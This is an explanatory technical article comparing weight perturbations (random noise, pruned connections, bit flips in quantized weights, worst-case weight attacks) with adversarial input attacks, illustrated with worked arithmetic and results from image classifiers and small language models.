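# Perturbing the weights of neural networks to test their robustness, compared with attacking their inputs

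## What is changed in a weight test and in an input attack

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of numbers called weights. Training fixes the weights, and the finished network applies the same ones to every input. Engineers call a network robust when small disturbances change its output little or not at all. An input attack, the more familiar test, changes the input and keeps the weights fixed, while a weight test does the reverse. Both usually measure a loss of accuracy, so their results are easy to confuse.

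A neural network is a function f(x, w) of an input x and weights w. For an image classifier, x is a list of pixel values, f gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. For a language model, x is a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the scores rank the candidates for the next token. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Biases are also stored parameters, so changing them counts as a weight change.

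### Inputs, weights and structure

An input attack replaces x by x + η, where η is a small change chosen to make the unaltered network fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label. To find the pattern, they used the gradient to work out which direction to move each pixel to increase the network's error, then moved every pixel by the same small amount. Text can't be changed by such tiny amounts, so attackers of language models search for whole prompts instead. Input tests can also be random. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box and estimate how large its mean squared error could become under random input noise of a given size.

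A weight perturbation replaces the weights w with w + δ. If δ is random, usually drawn from a Gaussian or uniform distribution, it is called weight noise. If δ is chosen to do the most damage within a size limit, called the perturbation budget, it is a worst-case perturbation. For a deep network, testers can normally only approximate the worst case, by following gradients. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) lets every weight in a layer move by at most ε, with a separate ε for each layer. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the budget as the number of parameters an attacker may alter and the number of bits within each.

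Architecture perturbations change the structure of the network. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) removed connections by setting a random share of the weights leading into a layer to zero, and removed whole units by setting all the weights leading into them to zero. These are also weight changes, each as large as the weight it deletes, but deleting a connection removes the information it carried, whereas noise only changes the emphasis that information gets. In their noise tests, Cheney et al. added Gaussian noise to every weight in a layer and expressed its spread as a multiple of the spread of that layer's weights.

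### Who or what could cause each change

Anyone who can send a system an input can attempt an input attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than submit queries and read the answers. Knowing the weights helps an input attacker a good deal, because the attacker can use them to compute the gradient without changing them. NIST lists control over a model's parameters as a separate capability.

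*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the situations in which outsiders can change a language model's weights: the developer has published them, someone has leaked them, or customers can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) through the developer's interface. In each case the tamperer normally alters a separate copy or version, so tampering is a serious concern for misuse of the model but much less of a threat to someone else's service.

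An attacker generally needs access to the machine, or at least to a neighbouring part of it, to corrupt a service that other people rely on. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who disturb memory cells without direct access to the memory holding the model, though with limited control over which bits change and how many. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the users most at risk from the fault its researchers found are those who manage cloud computing environments, not home or office users.

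Hardware faults can also change stored bits without an attacker. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how radiation, voltage noise and ageing components can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and how lowering the supply voltage raises the error rate further. Much server memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware repair a single wrong bit. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) examined 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 Nvidia Ampere graphics processors (GPUs) reported only 32 double-bit errors, which the codes can detect but not repair. The logs also contained 38,905 memory errors that the hardware had failed to contain, but a single GPU produced 99% of them. An average error rate can therefore mislead, since most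 machines have almost no errors and a defective one may have a very large number.

Huang, Di and Li (2026) point out in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that not every chip has full error correction. They flipped single bits in three language models to compare errors in stored weights with errors in the results of a computation. A weight error lasts for the whole answer, whereas a computation error affects one pass through the network. Average accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was 42.43% without errors. When an error occurred while the model was reading the prompt, accuracy fell to 40.18% for computation errors and 38.23% for weight errors.

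The calculations in a weight test are the same whatever caused the weights to change. *SANAI* (2026), a paper on protecting stored weights, models memory as a channel in which each bit flips with probability p, regardless of the reason. The cause does matter when judging how likely a given change is.

### The comparison on one linear unit

The smallest useful example is a single unit without any nonlinear function,

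y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose that no entry may change by more than e. An input change η moves y by w·η. The sum is largest when every ηᵢ has size e and the same sign as wᵢ, because then all the terms add up and none cancel:

input change: |Δy| ≤ e × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

A weight change δ moves y by δ·x, and the same argument gives

weight change: |Δy| ≤ e × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

With weights w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and inputs x = (1, 0, 2), the output is y = w·x = 0.7. If each input can change by at most e = 0.1, the change that raises y most gives x = (1.1, −0.1, 2.1) and y = 0.78. If each weight can change by the same amount instead, the change that raises y most gives w = (0.6, −0.2, 0.2) and y = 1.0. The second weight is left alone because its input is zero, so changing it would not affect y. For a given e, the largest possible change in y depends on the size of the weights in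 an input attack and on the size of the inputs in a weight test.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the input bound grows with n. If the weights have average size m, the bound is e × m × n, so when n is large, changes too small to notice in any one entry can add up to a large change in y. The weight bound grows with n in the same way.

A classifier's label depends on the gap between two scores, and here the two cases differ. Both output units receive the same input but each has its own weights. An input change pushes both scores together, and the gap moves by at most e × Σ|wᵢ − vᵢ|, where w and v are the weights of the two units. A weight change can raise one score and lower the other independently. Tsai and colleagues prove the matching bound for the last layer of a network, which is 2e times the summed sizes of the numbers entering that layer. (A change further back can also grow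 on its way through the layers that follow.)

The two changes also differ in which inputs they affect. An attacker must add η to every input they want the network to get wrong, and all other inputs give their usual result. In a single linear unit, the same η would work for all the attacked inputs, since its signs depend only on w. In a deep network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so attackers usually fit a new η each time, though Che and colleagues optimized their prompt attacks to work with any question.

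A weight change applies to every input the network receives, but its effect can vary, because a δ whose signs match one input may largely cancel on another. ReLU outputs are never negative, though, so if each weight of a unit in a later layer is raised by e, y rises for every input that gives the unit at least one nonzero value. One δ can then be the worst case for many inputs at once. The accuracy of a perturbed network is therefore usually averaged over many inputs that share the same δ, while an attack success rate on inputs counts separate attempts, each typically with its own η.

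Using the same e in both spaces therefore does not make the two tests equally hard. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.01 is one hundredth of the range, but in a layer whose weights are typically around 0.01, it is as large as the weights themselves. The number of values that can be changed also differs. VGG-19, a standard image classifier, has about 150,000 input values and about 144 million weights. Changes to an image can be measured against what a viewer can see, or against the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary picture file. Weights have no such natural reference, so testers have to pick a unit, such as the spread of the layer's weights, the spacing of the stored values or the number of flipped bits. Converting a result from one of these units to another requires further information about the network.

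### Random and worst-case changes

The bounds above are for changes with carefully matched signs, which practically never arise by chance. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each of size 1, and every weight changes by 0.001, with a separate coin toss deciding whether it goes up or down. Most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, so y typically moves by about 0.1. If the sign of each change instead matches the sign of its input, nothing cancels and y moves by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The effect is a hundred times larger, although each weight changes by the same amount. Random changes would have this effect only if all 10,000 signs happened to fall in one particular pattern.

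The factor is √n only when the inputs are all similar in size. In general, the random change has a typical effect of e × √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), and the aligned change has an effect of e × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|). If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs are nonzero, the two effects are 0.01 and 0.1, and the factor falls to 10. The same results hold for changes to the input, with w and x swapped.

Whole image classifiers show the same gap when their inputs are changed. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured a change by its overall length instead of its largest entry. They proved that, to alter the label given by a linear classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest change that does so. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between classes are nearly flat. For the ImageNet photographs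 they used, √d is about 400, and the random noise needed to change a label was plainly visible. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses a stricter standard, counting noise as harmful if even one random draw in a hundred changes the label. Under that standard, the factor for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs is still at least 15, compared with a √d of 50.

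Fawzi and colleagues also worked out the intermediate case, where an attacker can choose freely but only among m random directions. The factor is then √(d/m). When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so a little freedom of choice removes most of the protection that randomness offers. In four trained classifiers, the lengths they measured were on average within about 10% of this prediction. They tested only inputs. The arithmetic for one unit also holds for weights, but for a full network someone would have to check separately that the boundaries are as flat in weight space as in input space.

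Training results are further evidence that random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' network for classifying handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images. When they trained the same type of network with random noise on every pixel, as large as the attack's changes, it still misclassified 86.2%. Training on adversarial images reduced this to 17.9%.

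*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a serious objection to applying the linear picture to real networks. It reports markedly nonlinear behaviour even very near an input, and more of it in the direction of Goodfellow's attack than in random directions. The linear explanation requires an ordinary input and its adversarial version to lie in the same linear region, and they did not. The one-unit example is still correct arithmetic about a single sum, and still a reason to expect the effects of random and chosen changes to differ widely, but testers have to measure the size of that difference in a particular deep network.

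### One weight stored as an 8-bit integer

Many networks in use are quantized, which means that each weight is stored as a small integer and multiplied by a scale to recover its approximate value. A group of weights shares one scale. In the common INT8 format, the integers run from −128 to 127. The scale is usually the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 127, so a group whose largest absolute weight is 1.27 has a scale of 0.01. A weight near 0.85 is then stored as 85 and converted back to 85 × 0.01 = 0.85.

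In binary, 85 is 01010101. INT8 uses two's complement, in which the leftmost bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Zhang and colleagues use this integer to illustrate a bit flip. If the leftmost bit changes from 0 to 1, the integer becomes 85 − 128 = −43, and at a scale of 0.01 the weight becomes −0.43. The eight possible flips of this weight are as follows.

| Bit that flips | Integer afterwards | Weight afterwards | Change |
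|---|---|---|---|
| −128 (top bit) | −43 | −0.43 | −1.28 |
| 64 | 21 | 0.21 | −0.64 |
| 32 | 117 | 1.17 | +0.32 |
| 16 | 69 | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 93 | 0.93 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.81 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 87 | 0.87 | +0.02 |
| 1 (lowest bit) | 84 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

Rounding to the nearest integer perturbs a weight slightly, by at most half a step, or 0.005 here. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* treats quantization as a weight perturbation without an adversary. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by at most a few times as much as rounding can, but flipping the top bit changes it by 1.28, slightly more than the largest weight in the group.

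Wider formats have a far higher ceiling than 1.28. In the 16-bit floating-point format, some bits encode an exponent, and flipping the highest of these turns 0.85 into roughly 55,700. This is why engineers widely regard quantization as a protection against random bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) notes, however, that quantized networks usually keep some parameters in higher precision.

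Random bit flips also affect weights differently from Gaussian noise. The noise makes small changes to all the weights, and these tend to cancel, while bit flips leave most weights unchanged and change a few by a large amount. If every bit of an INT8 weight is equally likely to flip, the top bit alone accounts for three quarters of the mean squared change. Flips in the lowest bits are often harmless. Most of the flips that the error detector in *LM-Fix* (2025) missed were in these bits, and the missed flips made no meaningful difference to how well the language models predicted text.

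When the changes are few and large, the outcome depends much more on where they fall. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 random trials on an INT8 version of OPT-125M, a small language model, with about three flipped bits in every ten thousand. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, stayed close to normal in most trials. In 26 of them it went above 100, the threshold for catastrophic failure, and the worst reached 6,442. A later search found bits that could each cause such a collapse on their own.

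## Removing connections and adding noise in image classifiers

Random damage to a classifier's weights can be almost harmless in one layer and severely reduce accuracy in another. Cheney and colleagues showed this in 2017 on two trained networks, the eight-layer AlexNet from 2012 and the sixteen-layer VGG-16. Both networks are obsolete, so their exact figures are now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the same method. They damage one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and measure accuracy again without retraining.

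### AlexNet and VGG-16, one layer at a time

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by three dense layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The test images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cheney and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the five the network scored highest. By this measure, the undamaged AlexNet scored 79.1%, while random guessing would score 0.5%.

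Removing half of the connections into the third, fourth or fifth convolutional layer left accuracy at 70.8% or higher. The same damage brought it down to 60.7% in the second layer and 26.9% in the first. Even with over 70% of connections gone, AlexNet lost less than 30% of its performance if the damage was anywhere after the second convolutional layer, but it fell almost to chance if the damage was in the first. (These losses are shares of the original 79.1%, so a 30% loss leaves an accuracy of about 55%.)

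Removing whole units did more harm than removing the same share of connections at random. Removing 30% of AlexNet's first-layer filters cut its performance by over 70%, and removing half cut it by over 95%. Cheney and colleagues suggest that a filter may detect a feature no other filter detects, while a filter missing some connections still responds to a degraded version of its feature. They did not test this directly.

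Adding noise did less damage than removing connections. In VGG-16, adding Gaussian noise with the same spread as a layer's weights reduced performance by at most about 5% for any layer after the fifth, and doubling the noise reduced it by at most about 24%. Noise in earlier layers generally did more damage, but the second layer was an odd exception, with losses of only 3.6% at the lower noise level and 15.3% at the higher one.

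### Why the layers differ

One explanation is that an error in the first layer passes through all the others, and each can enlarge it. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, analysed networks with random weights and proved that, if the weights are large enough, a small change grows exponentially with the number of layers still ahead of it. They then added noise to single layers of a trained network that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Noise of magnitude 0.25 lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points when added to the first layer and by about 2 when added to the fifth.

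That result fits the theory, but it would also fit any other explanation for why early layers are fragile. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of depth, because it adds noise to the outputs of the units instead of the weights, in small networks whose hidden layers all have 20 units. Additive noise still reduced accuracy more in the first hidden layer than in the last. Depth therefore seems to matter, but it is probably not the only factor. Cheney and colleagues point out that if it were, the harm in AlexNet should have kept shrinking with depth, but it stopped shrinking after the third convolutional layer. It is also hard to explain by depth why the second layer of VGG-16 was so robust.

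Their preferred explanation is that the later layers are more redundant, because they receive many overlapping features while the first layer receives only pixels. The evidence for this is indirect. Removing connections from the later layers hardly changed accuracy until most were gone, whereas removing them from the first layer lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to the number removed.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested the related idea that trained networks have spare capacity. They reset one layer of a trained network to the random values it had before training. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, only the first layer was very sensitive to resetting. The later layers tolerated it better in wider networks and less well on the harder CIFAR-10 images, as one would expect if the tolerance came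 from spare capacity. How far a layer had moved from its starting values during training did not obviously predict its tolerance.

The spare capacity has limits. Giving any one layer fresh random values, instead of resetting it to its original ones, reduced this network to guessing. Resetting several layers together was also generally harmful, even when each could be reset alone with little harm.

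Which layers are sensitive also depends on the architecture. In VGG networks, as in AlexNet, the sensitive layers were the early ones. In ResNets, where skip connections carry a block's input around the block, Zhang, Bengio and Singer found sensitive layers throughout the network, typically at the start of each stage. The other blocks probably tolerate damage because the skip connection still delivers the signal. The researchers also trained ResNets without the more tolerant blocks. The error rate of ResNet-50 rose only from 8.4% to 9.2% on CIFAR-10, but from 34.7% to 41.5% on ImageNet, so blocks that seem unnecessary on an easy task may be needed on a harder one.

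Training affects how much a network relies on each layer, even when the architecture stays the same. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared fifty ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. They replaced one layer at a time with random values and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The first convolution and the final classification layer were critical in every network, but the importance of most other layers varied. For one convolution in the third stage, the change averaged 36% across the fifty networks but reached 95% in a network trained with PixMix, a method that alters the training images. Training on adversarial images made layers more critical mainly in the first two of the four stages.

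The finding that the first layer is fragile has been well supported since 2017, but we can't assume that the results for AlexNet's other layers apply to other networks. This is especially true of its first two dense layers, where removing up to 80% of the connections reduced performance by less than 5%. Cheney and colleagues attribute this to dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but they had no AlexNet trained without dropout for comparison.

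### Sparse networks, and easy and hard tasks

Cheney and colleagues removed connections at random. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, removed them both at random and in order of size. Their networks had three sparse layers of 1,000 units, with 1% of the possible connections, followed by a dense output layer. During training, the researchers repeatedly deleted some connections and added new ones elsewhere. The networks classified small greyscale images from MNIST and three similar datasets.

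Removing connections at random gradually lowered the networks' accuracy, which reached its minimum at around 80% removed. Removing the weakest connections first lowered accuracy only slightly, even at 80%, while removing the strongest first brought it to its minimum within the first few percent. Part of this difference arises because deleting the strongest 5% of connections is a much larger perturbation than deleting the weakest 5%. The AlexNet figures come from random removal, so they give little indication of how a deliberate choice of connections could affect accuracy.

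For noise, Sulyok and colleagues drew each change from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = w̄ × m,

where w̄ is the average size of the weights in the layer and m sets the strength. Accuracy fell quickly as m rose on all four datasets. They compared two ways of growing new connections, at random or by predicting useful links, but their results section and their discussion disagree on which produced the more noise-tolerant networks. The difference was slight in any case.

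Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, tested whether a network's tolerance to perturbation depends on its task. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units to distinguish two classes of image. On MNIST, the easy pair was 0 and 7, and the hard pair was 7 and 9. They added a random number to each weight, drawn uniformly between −a and a, with the same a throughout the network. Networks trained on the easy task tolerated this noise much better than those trained on the hard task, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

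With absolute noise, a network could look robust merely because its weights are large. This may partly explain the Fashion-MNIST results, where the easy-task networks had the larger spread of weights. On MNIST, the easy-task networks still did better even though their weights had the smaller spread, which made the noise larger relative to the weights.

The same researchers also binarized the networks, replacing each weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. This reduced the hard-task network's accuracy on MNIST to near chance. Adding a moderate amount of noise before binarizing raised its accuracy, but too much noise lowered it again. Binarization probably does damage by making the smallest weights count as much as the largest, even though the signs of the smallest weights may be mostly accidental. In support of this explanation, flipping the signs of some of the smallest weights also improved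 accuracy, as did deleting them. At some levels of deletion, the binarized hard-task network was more accurate than its full-precision original. The noise therefore helped by undoing some of the damage from binarization, and these experiments provide no evidence that it improves an ordinary network.

### Training a network to tolerate noise

Noise tolerance has a practical use in analog chips, which save energy by storing each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device. The stored value is never exactly right. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers to withstand such errors. Their noise formula is

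δ ~ N(0, max|wᵢ| × σ²),

where max|wᵢ| is the largest absolute weight in the filter. As printed, the formula scales the variance. The accompanying text describes noise that is a fixed fraction of the weight magnitude, which would instead require a standard deviation of σ × max|wᵢ|.

They compared two training methods. The first adds fresh random noise to the weights for each batch of training images. The second, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the error, then computes the training update at that point, so it trains against an approximate worst-case perturbation. The table shows the percent accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, at several levels of test noise.

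| Training | No noise | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| SAM (radius 0.3) | 80.3 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.9 |

Training with SAM worked better against small noise, while training with random noise worked better against large noise. Increasing SAM's perturbation did not help, because large worst-case steps drove training into flat regions where the gradient nearly vanished and learning stalled. Raising the perturbation gradually from zero eased the problem for both methods. When training with random noise, this increased accuracy at σ = 0.07 from 61.4% to 65.3%.

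Jacobson and colleagues also argue that engineers should train with more noise than they expect in use. They prove an upper bound on the error under noise. One of its two terms rises with the training noise and the other falls, so the bound may be tightest when the training noise differs from the noise in use. In the experiments, training at σ = 0.08 instead of 0.07 gained two percentage points when the noise in use was 0.07, but when it was 0.02, the best choice of stronger training noise gained only a hundredth of a point.

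They then simulated two kinds of analog memory, whose errors depend on the stored value in a more complicated way than the training noise did. On resistive memory (RRAM), which has large errors, the ordinary network scored 65.6%, the best SAM network 68.4% and the best network trained with random noise 74.3%. This is good evidence that training on simple Gaussian noise also helps against errors that follow a different pattern, at least in simulation. On SONOS flash memory, SAM scored 80.8% and the ordinary network 79.3%. The ordinary network scored the same without any noise, so the flash errors did not measurably reduce its accuracy, and SAM's lead there reflects its better accuracy in general. Neither simulation covers bit errors, which call for a different kind of training.

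### How the noise scale changes the ranking

These experiments measure noise on different scales. Jankowski and colleagues used an absolute scale, Sulyok and colleagues measured noise relative to the layer's average weight, and Jacobson and colleagues measured it relative to the largest weight in a filter. Each change can also be made proportional to the weight it alters. The choice of scale can change which network looks more robust.

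Two example networks each have two layers of weights, a single input x = 1 and no nonlinear function. Every first-layer weight is 1, so every hidden unit outputs 1. The narrow network has 4 hidden units, and its second-layer weights are all 0.25. The wide network has 100 hidden units, with one second-layer weight of 0.901 and 99 weights of 0.001. Both networks output y = 1.

Adding independent noise with standard deviation s to the second layer typically changes y by s × √4 = 2s in the narrow network and s × √100 = 10s in the wide one. Noise in the first layer affects y only through the second-layer weights v, so it typically changes y by s × √(v₁² + v₂² + …), which is 0.5s in the narrow network and 0.9s in the wide one. The table gives the typical change in y when only one layer has noise.

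| Standard deviation of the noise | Narrow, layer 1 | Narrow, layer 2 | Wide, layer 1 | Wide, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for every weight | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 10% of the layer's average weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10% of each weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10% of the layer's largest weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

When noise of the same absolute size is added to the second layer of both networks, the narrow network is five times as robust as the wide one. When the noise is scaled to the layer's average weight, the wide network is five times as robust as the narrow one. The narrow network is again more robust when the noise is proportional to each weight, because the wide network's output depends almost entirely on one weight. The scale of the noise also changes which layer of the wide network looks more fragile. The second layer looks eleven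 times as fragile as the first under absolute noise, but the first looks nine times as fragile as the second when the noise is scaled to the layer's average weight.

In AlexNet, the weights of the first convolutional layer have a standard deviation of 0.0559 and those of the first dense layer 0.00229, so one unit of relative noise is 24 times as large in the convolutional layer. Cheney and colleagues chose the relative scale because of this difference. We can't tell from their removal tests whether that choice exaggerated the first layer's weakness, because deleting a weight changes it by its own size and is therefore also a relative perturbation. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Raghu and colleagues is a better check because both layers received the same amount of noise, and the first was still far more fragile.

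*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) rates each layer by its midpoint noise level, a measure of how much noise the layer tolerates before accuracy collapses. This single number is a convenient summary, but the ranking of layers can change depending on whether the score is in absolute or relative units.

The effect of absolute noise also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. But the same absolute noise on the outgoing weights then has twice the effect on the next layer. Scaling the noise relative to the weights largely avoids this problem, and the best scale depends on what causes the errors. The largest weight is a natural reference for analog memory, because the chip has to fit all the weights into the range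 of its devices, and for INT8 rounding, because it sets the size of the rounding steps.

Even on one scale, the ranking can depend on how much noise the tester adds. Jacobson and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with WRN-16-5, a shallower and wider relative, after training both with random noise. The wider network was more accurate at σ = 0.02 (79.4% to 77.7%) but less accurate at σ = 0.07 (59.1% to 61.4%). Accuracy varied by about three points between draws of the larger noise, so the second gap is not conclusive by itself. However, the order also reversed when they trained both networks with SAM.

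## Perturbing inputs and weights in the same network

The experiments so far changed only the weights, so they can't show whether a network that tolerates weight changes also withstands input attacks. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) perturbed the inputs and weights of the same small networks, separately and together. Training a network to resist input attacks left it less robust to weight changes than ordinary training did. They also derived an upper bound on how much a network's output can change when both its inputs and weights are perturbed.

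### How the two errors reach the output

A network with three layers of weights and two units per layer is enough to show how the bound works. It has no biases, applies ReLU after the first two layers, and takes the input x = (1, 1).

| Layer | Weights of first unit | Weights of second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, −0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| 3 | (1, 0), class A | (0, 1), class B | (2, 0.5) |

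Class A leads by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Suppose each input and each weight in the second layer can change by at most 0.1.

The input error enters at the first layer. As in the single linear unit, a weighted sum changes by at most 0.1 times the sum of its absolute weights. The absolute weights add up to 1 for both units, so each weighted sum is off by at most 0.1. ReLU can't enlarge this error, because its outputs for two numbers are never further apart than the numbers themselves.

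The weight error enters at the second layer. The values arriving there add up to 2, so it contributes at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to each unit. The input error also passes through this layer. The larger of the two sums of absolute weights is 2, but the weight error can add 0.1 to each of the two absolute weights in that sum, so the layer can multiply the input error by up to 2.2, from 0.1 to 0.22. Each second-layer output is therefore off by at most 0.2 + 0.22 = 0.42.

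In the last layer, the weights for A and B differ by 1 in each of two positions, so the gap between the two scores changes by at most 2 × 0.42 = 0.84.

Tsai and colleagues' own example has one more layer between the perturbed layer and the last. For that network the bound is

change in gap ≤ D × R₃ × [ε_w × S + ε_x × R₁ × (R₂ + d × ε_w)].

Here ε_x and ε_w are the input and weight budgets, and Rₖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit of layer k. S is the sum of the values entering the perturbed layer, d is the number of weights into each of its units, and D is the summed difference between the two classes' last-layer weights. The factors outside the brackets multiply both errors equally.

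One term, d × ε_w × ε_x, contains both budgets and is zero if either budget is zero. In the three-layer example, the bound is 0.40 for the input change alone and 0.40 for the weight change alone. This term adds 0.04, so the bound for both changes together is 0.84.

The term matters much more when every layer's weights can change, because each layer's sum of absolute weights can grow. The networks in the experiment take 784 pixels and have layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. With a weight budget of 0.01, the sums in the first three layers can grow by 7.84, 1.28 and 0.64. The difference between two classes' last-layer weights can also grow by 0.64. The product of these four numbers is about 4.1, so the bound would multiply the input error by 4.1 even if all the trained weights were zero. Doubling the weight budget doubles all four numbers and raises the product to about 66.

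### When the bound guarantees the answer

The margin between two classes is the gap between their scores. The network's answer can't change if its margin over every other class is larger than the bound. In the small example, the margin is 1.5 and the bound is 0.84, so A stays the answer under every permitted combination of changes. With both budgets at 0.2, the bound rises to 1.76 and the guarantee no longer holds.

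Even when the bound no longer guarantees the answer, there may be no perturbation within the budgets that changes it. This network is small enough to calculate the worst combination exactly. With both budgets at 0.1, the margin falls from 1.5 to 0.97, a drop of 0.53, compared with the 0.84 that the bound allows. With both at 0.2, the margin falls to 0.48, and the answer is still A.

Most of the slack in the bound comes from the input error. The bound assumes that every unit can have its largest possible error at once, each with the most harmful sign. The weight change can produce all these errors together here, so the bound of 0.40 for the weight change alone is exact. Because the input change can't do this, alone it lowers the margin by at most 0.15.

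In their companion paper on weights alone, Tsai and colleagues describe deeper networks for which the weight bound is also exact, but these have special patterns of weights. In an ordinary network, each layer makes the bound looser. Reducing the bound during training is still useful because it shrinks the quantities that let errors grow, but a large bound is not evidence that a network is fragile.

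### The experiment on handwritten digits

Tsai and colleagues trained six networks on MNIST. Some had adversarial images among their training examples, some had a penalty based on the bound, and some had both:

loss = classification loss + α × (input part of the bound) + β × (weight part of the bound).

The classification loss is the usual measure of error during training, and α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

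| Network | Largest pixel change in training images | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0 | 0 |
| Weight-trained | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial with weight penalty, version 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Adversarial with weight penalty, version 2 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Joint penalty | none | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The attack changed pixels and weights at the same time. At each of 100 steps, it computed the gradient of the loss, moved every pixel by 0.01 and every weight by 0.0005 in the direction that increased the loss, and pulled back any value that had moved past its limit. The attack was repeated for a grid of input and weight limits, and the accuracies were combined into a single score, the area under the curve (AUC), which is higher when accuracy stays high over more of the grid.

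The adversarially trained network tolerated weight changes less well than the standard one. The weight-trained network was only slightly better than the standard one against input changes. The three networks trained for both kinds of change scored clearly higher than the other three. The best was one of the two that combined adversarial images with a weight penalty. Its AUC was about 24% higher, in relative terms, than the adversarially trained network's.

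These comparisons don't fully isolate the effects of each kind of training. The weight-trained network had the same penalty on the input part of the bound as on the weight part, though with an input budget of only 0.01, so it doesn't show the effect of training for weight changes alone. The adversarially trained networks were trained with different optimization settings from the others, which could have affected their tolerance to weight changes. All the networks were tested with the same absolute weight budgets, which can favour those with larger weights.

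The companion paper reports the same architecture's accuracy under weight attacks. Tsai and colleagues used 200 steps and compared a standard network with one trained using a penalty from the weight-only bound.

| Largest change per weight | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3 | 80.3 |
| 0.005 | 19.0 | 50.2 |
| 0.008 | 9.7 | 39.9 |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 39.8 |
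| 0.02 | 8.9 | 39.6 |

A change of 0.008 per weight reduced the standard network's accuracy to chance. The second network did much better, but its accuracy hardly fell when the budget rose from 0.008 to 0.02. A worst-case change should normally do more damage when the budget more than doubles, so the search had probably stopped finding worse changes. The second network's true worst-case accuracy may be well below 39.6%.

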